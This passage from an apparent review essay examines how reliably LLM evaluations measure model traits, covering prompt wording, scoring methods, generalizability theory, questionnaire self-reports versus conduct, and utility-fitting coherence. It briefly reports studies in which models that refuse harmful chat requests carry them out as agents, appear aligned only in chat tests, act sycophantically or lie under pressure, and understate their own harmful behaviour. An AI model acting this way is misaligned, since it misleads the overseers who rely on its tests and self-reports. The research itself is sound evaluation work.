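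A model whose answers did not depend on race at all would also produce part of this pattern. It would give nearly the same answers for both groups under any one signal, but its answers would still vary between signals because a dialect or an old conversation brings in other information. The correlation of 0.98 is therefore no evidence of discrimination, and for names and earlier conversations the average difference between groups was close to zero. Dialect and explicit labels more often produced a gap. A claim about "how GPT-5.2 treats Black users" should specify the signal, or be based on an average over several signals that real users send.

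A change of language raises a similar difficulty. In a study in *Royal Society Open Science*, Chinese researchers gave a 60-question personality inventory to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. All five took it in English and Chinese, and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also took it in French, with 30 repetitions of each test. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report on the study, several models answered visibly differently in different languages. The repetitions guard against mistaking random variation for an effect of language, but the study used only one translation, so its wording could also have affected the answers. The words for "reserved" or "assertive" may carry different overtones in Chinese, and a model trained on Chinese text may have learned how people describe themselves in Chinese.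 The finding is still enough to show that anyone who calls a chatbot "agreeable" on the basis of such a test needs to specify the language, though whether the answers predict conduct is a separate question.

### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Some of the variation between prompts comes from sources other than the model. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that crude scoring had produced much of it. One common way to score a multiple-choice question ignores the written answer and compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. Another searches the reply for an exact pattern, such as "Answer: B". Both can fail when a model can answer correctly but phrases the answer in an unexpected way, and a new prompt can change the phrasing without changing the model's ability to answer.

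Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that presented the same task with different instructions and option labels. They scored the answers in the traditional way and also with a second language model, which saw the correct answer and judged whether the reply matched it. The two methods gave very different results for Gemma 2, a small model from Google, on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge. Under traditional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

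Rankings also became steadier across templates, with the average rank correlation among the four open models on ARC-Challenge rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Results on MATH support the explanation. The traditional scoring program there already recognised equivalent ways to write an expression, and rankings correlated at 0.96 under either scoring method. Human annotators also largely agreed with the judge.

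Messing tested models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with four wordings of the instructions. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and all effects involving the prompt together made up 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded that wording, but he calculated that counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%, which could have made the models look much more sensitive to wording.

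Hua and colleagues show that average accuracy on questions with a known answer can be much steadier than the early studies suggested. Their results give less support to comparisons between similar models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, judge scoring raised the rank correlation among the four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, and a ranking is easier to reproduce when some of the models are far apart in performance.

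Individual answers are less steady than averages. For the human check, annotators marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model for each benchmark. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template, and on GPQA Diamond only 52% were. Changes from right to wrong roughly offset changes from wrong to right, so the average stayed about the same. That is fine for someone who wants to know the average, but a user with one question may get a right answer under one template and a wrong answer under another.

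Better scoring also would not make the survey results more consistent. A judge can recognise that "Paris" and "the French capital" are the same answer, but "very important" and "rather important" are different opinions. When a model moved along the scale after Khan and colleagues reversed the options, its stated opinion had changed.

Using a model as judge can itself add variation. Swapping one judge for another barely changed the scores in Hua and colleagues' study, where the judge was given the correct answer. The choice of judge mattered much more in Messing's study of AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which judges decide without an answer key whether a reply is unsafe. Messing used replies from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, disagreements between judges over particular replies added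 another 16.7%, and prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. A tester who reworded this benchmark many times but kept a single judge would have found a steady result and missed the main source of uncertainty.

By contrast, *Brittlebench* (2026) found that small changes to the input affected every model it examined, that changes to surface form had the largest effect, and that commercial frontier models were about as susceptible as open ones. Messing cites its estimate that such changes explain nearly half of the variance in performance, far more than his own figure of 2.7%. The results may differ because the studies altered different things. Hua and Messing mainly varied the instructions around a question and kept the question itself intact, and in *Brittlebench* the effect depended strongly on which part of the prompt changed. *Brittlebench* also suggests that a language model's paraphrases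 might make questions easier by putting them into more standard language. If so, the templates that GPT-4o wrote for Hua and colleagues may have been easier for models than the range of prompts that people type. None of these experiments covers the models released in the second half of 2026, so we don't yet know whether the newest ones are less sensitive to such changes.

### Generalizability theory with models as the objects measured

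A three-point shift from rewording a prompt matters little if the models being compared are 20 points apart, but a lot if they are one point apart. Generalizability theory puts the effect of wording and the differences between models on the same scale. The tester first decides what the scores should distinguish, in this case models, and then which conditions to treat as interchangeable, such as several equivalent prompts and a set of test items. Each model answers every item under each prompt, perhaps several times.

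Statistical software can then divide the variation in the scores into components. The model component reflects how far the models' long-run averages differ, and it is the signal. The model-by-prompt component arises when some models do better with one prompt and others with another. The model-by-item component arises in the same way from items. The residual, in the simplest case, is variation from run to run. If a test uses P prompts, I items and R runs of each combination, the generalizability coefficient is

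G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × prompt)/P + V(model × item)/I + V(residual)/(P × I × R)]

where V stands for the variance component in parentheses. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores on this test and their scores on another test of the same design, with fresh prompts and fresh items.

Suppose a tester wants to compare models on caution, and a pilot study gives a model component of 4, a model-by-prompt component of 6, a model-by-item component of 30 and a residual of 60. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that no particular combination of model, prompt and item has an effect of its own. The tester can afford 500 calls per model. One plan is to write one careful prompt, apply it to 50 items and run each item ten times:

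G = 4 / (4 + 6/1 + 30/50 + 60/500) = 4 / (4 + 6 + 0.6 + 0.12) = 0.37

The other is to write ten equivalent prompts and run each of the 50 items once under each prompt:

G = 4 / (4 + 6/10 + 30/50 + 60/500) = 4 / (4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.12) = 0.75

Both designs average over 500 calls, which reduces the residual's contribution to 0.12 even though the residual is by far the largest component. The model-by-prompt component is only a tenth as large, but it exceeds the signal, and nothing reduces it when there is only one prompt. One prompt with 500 items and one run gives 0.39, and no number of items or runs could raise a single-prompt design above 4/(4 + 6), or 0.40.

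If the tester has 500 different items, a still better plan is to use each of the ten prompts for 50 of the items and give every model the same pairings. The error terms are then 6/10, 30/500 and 60/500, and the coefficient is 0.84.

The first plan is dangerous because its results look reliable when the test is repeated. If the tester ran the same prompt on the same 50 items again, the effects of that prompt and those items would recur and look like stable differences between the models. The expected correlation between the two rounds would be 10.6/10.72, or 0.99. The tester could truthfully report that the test is almost perfectly repeatable, even though its ranking of the models would agree only weakly with the ranking from an equally good prompt.

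Whether 0.37 is the right figure depends on the claim. For a company that will always use this one prompt, the model-by-prompt component is part of the signal, and moving the 6 there from the error gives 10/10.72, or 0.93. Generalizability theorists call a condition fixed if it is the only one of interest, and random if it stands for many others. The same data can therefore support the claim that Model A is more cautious than Model B with this prompt without supporting the claim that it is more cautious in general.

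The coefficient also applies only to comparisons between models. If one wording makes every model ten points more cautious, the ranking stays the same, but a claim that a model is cautious 90% of the time becomes unreliable. For claims about absolute levels, the theory has a second coefficient, which also counts these overall shifts as error and is never higher than the first.

### Applications to models and to their ratings

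Many published applications measure something other than models. The worked example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* uses language models to rate 120 written requests by learners of English. Differences between models therefore count as error, whereas they were the signal in the example about caution. The data are simulated, but they show a familiar pattern. Five runs of one model with one prompt agreed at about 0.93, while the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was 0.74. Using five runs raised the coefficient to 0.78, and using four ratings from two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. These results concern how well the models sort the learners, not how consistently the models themselves behave across situations.

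Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 treats models as the objects of measurement. The benchmark has 89 command-line tasks for agents, and the data cover 17 models in six scaffolds. The leaderboard's margins of error include only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and by those margins four of the 16 gaps between neighbouring models were clear. Messing estimated that variation in how well particular models fit particular scaffolds had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Once he allowed for that and for the choice of tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 neighbouring pairs. Requiring intervals not to overlap is a cautious criterion, and a team committed to one scaffold could treat the scaffold as fixed. But the leaderboard doesn't support the claim that either of two neighbouring models is the better agent in general.

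Researchers increasingly use human personality inventories to describe and compare language models, as Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) note in *Personality Without Persons?* Suppose that differences between models made up only a few per cent of the variance in scores on such an inventory. This could mean that the answers depend mostly on other things, or that nearly all the models answer alike because their developers trained them towards similar manners. In the second case, "agreeable" might be a fair description of the whole group, but the inventory would still be a poor way to tell models apart.

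That ambiguity comes from the method, which defines the signal as the spread among the models chosen. Adding a few very weak models to a study will raise the coefficient without improving the test, much as the three commercial models raised the rank correlation on GPQA Diamond. For a claim about one model, a tester should directly report how much that model's behaviour varies from prompt to prompt.

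Estimates from a handful of prompts are also very rough. In the simulated study of learners, the variance due to prompts was 0.053, but with only four prompts the 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. The tutorial recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent.

A high coefficient can also come from a shared bias. The simulated raters gave longer answers higher marks than human raters did, and because they all did so under every prompt, the calculation counted the preference for length as part of the signal. Similarly, if all ten prompts in the invented test list the certain sum first, a high coefficient could reflect a habit of picking the first option rather than caution.

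## Questionnaire answers compared with conduct

A model can answer a question about itself the same way under every wording and still act in ways that contradict that answer. To check for this, researchers give the model a questionnaire about itself and a task that should reveal the same tendency, then correlate the results. Psychologists call the questionnaire answers self-reports. The term doesn't imply introspection, since a model could learn to give the same answers from text about AI assistants or from training to sound helpful.

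### Big Five scores and four tasks

Most of these studies use the Big Five, which describes human personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire to six open models, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After that training, the models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and most of their scores varied less from run to run. Taken alone, the questionnaire results suggest that the training gave the models a stable personality.

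Han and colleagues then tested 12 assistants, from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, at the risk of hitting a penalty card. In a test of implicit bias, it assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to two social groups. It also answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice, and it judged moral dilemmas before and after a user took the opposite view. For each trait and task, the researchers took an expected direction from studies of people, which show, for example, that agreeable people conform more. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was the only model clearly above chance.

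Requiring trait scores to predict behaviour in the same direction as in humans is debatable, because a score that reliably predicted the opposite behaviour would still be useful. A more serious problem is that the differences in each model's scores may have arisen by chance. The study ran each model under 27 settings, which combined three temperatures, three bland system prompts and three repetitions, and tested whether the model's scores and behaviour varied together across them. But there is little reason to expect a model to be more agreeable at one temperature than at another. If its scores differ between settings only by chance, they can't predict its behaviour, even if the model has a stable level of agreeableness that sets it apart from other models.

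Persona prompts produce much larger differences. When a prompt told the models to be agreeable, their agreeableness scores rose so much that a statistical model could predict from them whether the persona was in place. The models' willingness to give in to the user predicted this weakly at best, and mostly not at all. A persona of strong self-control changed the questionnaire answers but barely changed how the models played the card game. On these two tasks, the prompts that most easily produce a chosen personality profile did not produce the conduct that goes with it in people.

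### Asking about the act itself

The Big Five may be too general to predict specific conduct. An item such as "I see myself as someone who worries a lot" doesn't name a specific act or setting, and Mischel found that broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which questions name the act and the setting and cover a person's attitude to the act, felt pressure from others, sense of control and intention. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20.

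The study tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, on the same four tasks. Each task had two questionnaires, each about a different strategy. Before the card game, for example, a model rated from 1 to 7 how firmly it intended to follow "a loss-averse strategy" or "a gain-seeking strategy" over the next 20 rounds. With 27 settings and two strategies, each model supplied about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per task. Kocielnik and colleagues correlated self-report with behaviour within each model, then averaged the correlations across models.

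When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and conduct averaged about 0.40 on the three tasks that involve deliberate choice, within the human range. The most predictive Big Five trait on each of those tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Of 88 Big Five correlations across all tasks and models, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Models differed greatly, with Claude Haiku 4.5 averaging 0.75 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.53, which means the older model's conduct tended to be the opposite of its answers.

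Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings:

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to the user on moral dilemmas | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
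| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sorting words by social group | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across conversations when all tasks were pooled. For Qwen3 235B, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

### A common cause or priming

A model's questionnaire answers could agree with its conduct through either of two mechanisms. One is a common cause, where a single stable tendency, presumably left by training, shapes both the answers and the conduct. The other is priming, where the questionnaire is still in the context when the model acts, and the model continues in line with its answers. Both produce a correlation within a conversation, but only a common cause should produce one between conversations, where the earlier answers are not in the context.

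The questionnaires clearly primed the models in the moral dilemmas. With no questionnaire in the conversation, the models gave in to the user on 55% of the dilemmas. They gave in on 43% after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and on 0% after one about independent judgement, so a tester who gave the independence questionnaire first would have found no sycophancy. The Big Five inventory recommends no strategy, but it had a similar effect. With it in the conversation, the models gave in on 17% of the dilemmas, and in the card game they turned over 13.2 cards a round instead of 8.9.

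The high correlations between answers and behaviour probably came more from the questions than from the answers. On every task except the card game, the data for the new questionnaire form two clusters, one for each strategy, so a high correlation mostly means that a model endorsed one strategy more than the other and also followed it more closely. Kocielnik and colleagues checked whether models with a stronger stated preference between the two strategies also changed their behaviour more. The correlation was 0.46 in the card game but −0.02 for the moral dilemmas, where the named strategy changed what the models did, but the size of the change was unrelated to how firmly they had endorsed it.

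Part of the new questionnaire's advantage over the Big Five comes from naming a strategy, which a general inventory never does. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that this difference was deliberate. They argue that noise doesn't explain the Big Five's failure, because the items for each trait agreed well with one another. But when the Big Five was repeated in a new conversation under the same settings, the scores correlated with the earlier ones at only 0.01 to 0.10, so the differences between settings were nearly all chance. The earlier study has the same weakness.

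The best evidence for a common cause is the correlation between attitudes to confidence and actual confidence ratings, which fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Most of it comes from three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had correlations of 0.86 or more across conversations, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. Kocielnik and colleagues call this case provisional. Finding the shared cause would require measurements inside the models, which isn't possible with the commercial ones.

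The word-sorting result is just as stable, but it is the opposite of what the models' stated intention would predict. The models endorsed unbiased sorting and then mostly sorted the words along stereotyped lines, with or without the questionnaire in view. Training may have shaped what they say about bias more than the associations they use.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. Self-reports became more repeatable across conversations, but no model that had lost the link between report and behaviour regained it. This is a weak test of personas in general, because it is unclear how such characters should respond to moral dilemmas. A persona can evidently change conduct when it describes that conduct. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used persona statements graded by appetite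 for risk, and agents' measured risk-taking rose with the grade (rank correlation 0.94), although agents with the two lowest grades behaved identically.

### Questionnaires written for models

Correlations within one model don't show whether a questionnaire can tell models apart. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. To address the objection that human traits may not fit machines, he wrote 300 items about things language models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models. The answers fell into five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. By the usual standards the scores were very reliable, with items agreeing closely and results repeating almost perfectly across runs.

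Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five qualities. Across models, self-reports correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average. The correlation was low partly because the ratings were only moderately reliable, but they were reliable enough that a much stronger relationship would have shown up. People rated guardedness most consistently, and its correlation with self-reports was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as nearly two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but with 25 models that figure is very uncertain, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote.

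Models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three model judges and at 0.18 with those of people. The evidence that this difference is real is weak, but a developer who checked the self-reports only against model judges could have concluded that they were valid.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched the two measures more closely by turning questionnaire statements into scenarios that called for a decision. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most chose the impulsive option more than half the time. The scenarios were only described in text, so the gap is between two kinds of written answer, and it doesn't show which is closer to what the models would do with real tools.

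### From a questionnaire to an agent

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that last step most. Safety questionnaires assume that results carry over from the situations tested to others, which they call situation-generalisation, and from a bare model to an agent, which they call scaffold-generalisation. They concentrate on the second assumption and list four ways answering a questionnaire differs from working as an agent.

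Questionnaires and agentic tasks give a model different inputs, such as a plain statement about retirement in one and an email buried in office chatter in the other. In a questionnaire, someone has already picked out the morally relevant fact, whereas an agent may have to notice it. The outputs differ because a questionnaire usually offers a few fixed options, while an agent assembles its own course of action from small steps, each of which may look harmless. An agent also gets feedback and can adjust its plan over hundreds of steps. The processing that leads to an action differs too, because the agent's scaffold prompts it to plan and supplies it with memory. An answer about a hypothetical case could still be accurate as a report of how the model would act, but the model would have to be both able and inclined to predict its own behaviour correctly.

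Some of their evidence is only loosely relevant. For example, they cite gains in accuracy from tools and planning, which show that scaffolds change what a model can do but reveal little about its values. Their most relevant evidence comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models which refused harmful requests in chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, without any jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Neither study used a questionnaire. But refusing a request is already a kind of conduct, and if refusals don't carry over to agents, there is less reason to expect self-descriptions to.

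*PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines both assumptions with one questionnaire. Four models and two agent frameworks took a Big Five inventory, first in neutral conditions and then in 12 contexts: six places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. Across the 39,240 records, scores were steady in neutral conditions but changed greatly in the other contexts. After a "divorce", GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points on a scale with a maximum of 60 and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, while Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14. These changes are larger than rewording a question would be expected to produce, and they are in addition to the effects of language described earlier.

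The prompts told the models to take the context into account, so part of the change comes from following instructions. A model asked to answer as someone who has just been divorced has reason to report more worry, as a good actor would in that role. The result therefore shows that a personality score describes the model together with the situation in its prompt, not that the models' dispositions are fragile. The comparison with human life events is harder to use because the coefficients in its table don't match the point changes in the text. For example, Claude's coefficient for divorce is 0.071, although two of its traits fell by more than 12 points.

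The two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, both ran on GPT-4o-mini. In several of the places, the bare model's conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points, CAMEL's traits by 4 to 6, and AutoGen's conscientiousness by nearly 20. The same model gave very different answers depending on the software around it, even before it was given a task. If a bare model's questionnaire score doesn't predict an agent's answers to the same questionnaire, it is a poor basis for predicting the agent's actions.

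### Self-reports that did predict

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young treat scaffold-generalisation as an open empirical question and concede that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for risks confined to chat. The positive results so far are consistent with this. The three models whose attitudes to confidence matched their ratings did so across separate conversations, and models' descriptions of their verbosity agreed somewhat with their replies. Both results come from bare models, so they support limited generalisation across situations but do not test agents.

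In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) included agents and asked for more specific predictions. They cite several studies in which stated values or preferences predicted behaviour in particular settings, including forced-choice work by Mazeika and colleagues. They object that such studies lack a baseline prediction made without consulting the model. If most assistants behave alike, a model can predict its own conduct fairly well just by knowing what assistants are like.

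Researchers measured nine kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaches of policy by agents. In the sycophancy test, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They then asked the model to estimate these rates. Llama 3.3 70B estimated 0% for every subject. Across 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, predictions from a description of the situation had a correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24.

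The same question about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model better still, at 0.35. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was to lower the estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own peculiarities. Models differed most on two evaluations of agents, where self-knowledge would have been most useful, but self-reports from a description correlated with behaviour there at 0.01 and 0.08. Those results are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than the chat results, because a model can't easily foresee a long interaction from a short description.

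A model's self-report can be informative about assistants in general without adding anything about that particular model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoided self-description by making models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that all 20 models tested had similar preferences. When preferences are this similar, a generic answer would be right for nearly every model.

Training may give a model more knowledge of itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did this better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests it had access to information that the records don't contain. The survey also describes a contrary result from Song and colleagues, who found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own word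 probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a rival explanation of the positive findings, which is that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. An advantage in self-prediction therefore need not come from a model inspecting its own workings.

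An accurate prediction would be useful to a tester whichever explanation is right. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models became somewhat better at predicting that behaviour, and the training also changed it. The predictions therefore partly described the models as they were before the training. The improvement also didn't carry over well to other kinds of behaviour. A developer who used this method would have to test the retrained model's conduct again, which the self-report was supposed to make unnecessary.

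## How a method can make answers look coherent

A researcher can make a model choose between outcomes thousands of times, rather than asking it to describe itself, and check whether the choices fit a single ranking. A good fit is not enough to show that the ranking represents the model's values, because the researcher also decides which answers the model may give, which answers to average and which statistical model to fit. Each of these decisions can make the results look more consistent than the model's behaviour.

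### From A/B answers to a utility function

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether 23 language models have coherent preferences. In decision theory, preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A utility function can represent any preferences that meet both conditions by giving higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

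The study used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt showed two of them, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order, then recorded the share of the 20 answers that favoured each outcome. The samples were independent, so the model had no earlier answers in the conversation to stay consistent with. By default, the method covers about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, mostly ones that look close or that it has sampled little so far.

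The researchers then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next. In their version, the utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution with mean μx and variance σx², and

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Equal means give 50%, and a gap of one standard deviation gives 84%. Software adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages are close to the observed ones. The researchers then used the fitted utilities to predict which option the model would choose more often in pairs left out of the fitting.

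For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues report that 92.0% of these predictions were right, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fitting procedure therefore doesn't make random answers look coherent. Across models, prediction accuracy correlated at about 0.76 with scores on the MMLU exam. Preference cycles (x over y, y over z, but z over x) fell below 1% for the largest models.

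Mazeika and colleagues also repeated the procedure with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with other phrasings and option labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering logs. The resulting utilities correlated strongly. When they asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and grow more coherent with scale. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the procedure to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and also reports a good fit, with an average accuracy of 94.4% on held-out pairs.

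The fitted utilities predict further A/B answers, but it is less clear whether they describe something that lasts outside that format. If a list of outcomes runs from a coffee mug to an asteroid impact, the utilities fitted under different wordings will correlate highly even if the order of similar outcomes keeps changing. The utilities also depend on the persona. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

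### A model that always picks the first option

Suppose a model answers "A" whenever it is asked to choose between two outcomes. It picks x in all ten trials where x comes first and y in all ten where y comes first, so averaged over both orders it chose x in 10 of 20 trials. Every other pair gives the same result, so the software assigns all 500 outcomes the same mean utility and predicts a 50% chance of either choice for every pair. These predictions match the data perfectly, even for held-out pairs. Indifference between all outcomes is also complete and transitive, so the model's preferences would be formally perfect even though it ignored the options.

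This habit can't explain the main results of *Utility Engineering*. The study also measured how far a model's choices were from an even split. GPT-4o chose its preferred option in a pair 90.3% of the time on average, whereas the imaginary model would score the minimum of 50%. But real models sometimes answer by position when two outcomes are close, and averaging the two orders makes those pairs look like indifference. Reporting the orders separately would distinguish the two cases. A model that chose at random would pick x about five times out of ten in each order, while the imaginary model would pick it ten times in one order and never in the other.

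Mazeika and colleagues argue that answering by position is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000 it always took the car. These changes show that the model wasn't ignoring the options, but a model that prefers one option at $3,000 could give the same answers. Suppose a model values the car at $4,000 and adds $2,000 to the value of whichever option is listed first. At $3,000 it prefers the car by $1,000 but still picks "A" in both orders, and at $10,000 and $1,000 it answers as GPT-4o did.

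They also found that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices, and they take this as strong evidence for the indifference explanation. But averaging cancels out the order effect, so it would improve the fit whatever caused the effect. Offering a neutral option tests for indifference more directly. When Khan and colleagues did this, GPT-4o stopped ranking lives by country. However, as discussed earlier, a model may also choose the neutral answer because it is the socially acceptable one.

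### Opposite rankings in one average

Averaging over framings can also hide disagreement between them. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes x, y, z when asked what it would prefer and when asked what it would choose, but z, y, x when asked what it would recommend. Its answers are consistent within each framing. In the pooled answers, x beats y, y beats z and x beats z, each by two to one. These majorities are transitive, so the tester would report a single ranking, x, y, z, with some noise. If the pair x and z were held out, utilities fitted to the other two pairs would correctly predict the majority for x.

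If all outcomes are equally variable, and x beats y and y beats z 67% of the time each, the formula predicts that x beats z about 81% of the time. Here x beats z only 67% of the time, which is a sign of the problem. The simplest check is to fit each framing separately, as Mazeika and colleagues did in their robustness tests, or to hold out a whole framing instead of a few pairs. Utilities fitted to the first two framings would mispredict every choice in the third.

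| Check | Always picks the first option | Reverses its ranking in one framing |
|---|---|---|
| Count cycles in the pooled majorities | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Predict held-out pairs | Not exposed: 50% predicted and observed | Not exposed: every majority is right |
| Compare the two option orders | Exposed | Not exposed |
| Compare framings, or hold one out | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Make one option much better | Exposed: the choices don't change | May not be exposed |

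Pooling can also create a contradiction that no single framing contains. If three framings produce the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, then two thirds of the pooled answers favour x over y, two thirds favour y over z, and two thirds favour z over x. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that it explains much of the inconsistency in models' choices. They gave seven open models every pair from lists of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. Depending on the task, the models picked the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger city or the longer-lived isotope.

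Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, x should beat z at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. The models violated this condition by more than chance would explain in nearly all cases, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

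A model can fail the test even if it has only one ranking. The test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item, but the formula in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance. Under that formula, a top-ranked outcome whose utility varies a lot might beat the lowest-ranked one only 58% of the time, even though a middle outcome whose utility varies less beats the lowest almost always. But no choice of means and variances in the formula can produce a cycle like the one in the choices of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

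Finding several rankings in a model's answers does not necessarily mean that the model has several sets of values. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference in values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the rankings independently and that correlated noise could produce similar data. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas.

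Even a count of cycles needs a baseline. If a model chose between three outcomes by coin flips, a quarter of the triples would form cycles, and a model with one noisy ranking would also produce some. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of preferences between films, compares its count with simulations of both cases. The format of a test can also create the structure that the tester reports, a danger that *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026) points out for prompts that evaluators write from scratch. For instance, a forced choice guarantees an answer for every pair, whether or not the model has a preference.

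### Making one option better

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally still prefer A after A improves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to test the claims of *Utility Engineering* on newer models. They took outcomes from that paper's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After people and GPT-5.5 checked the sets, 100 remained. Each model then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, seeing each pair ten times in each order.

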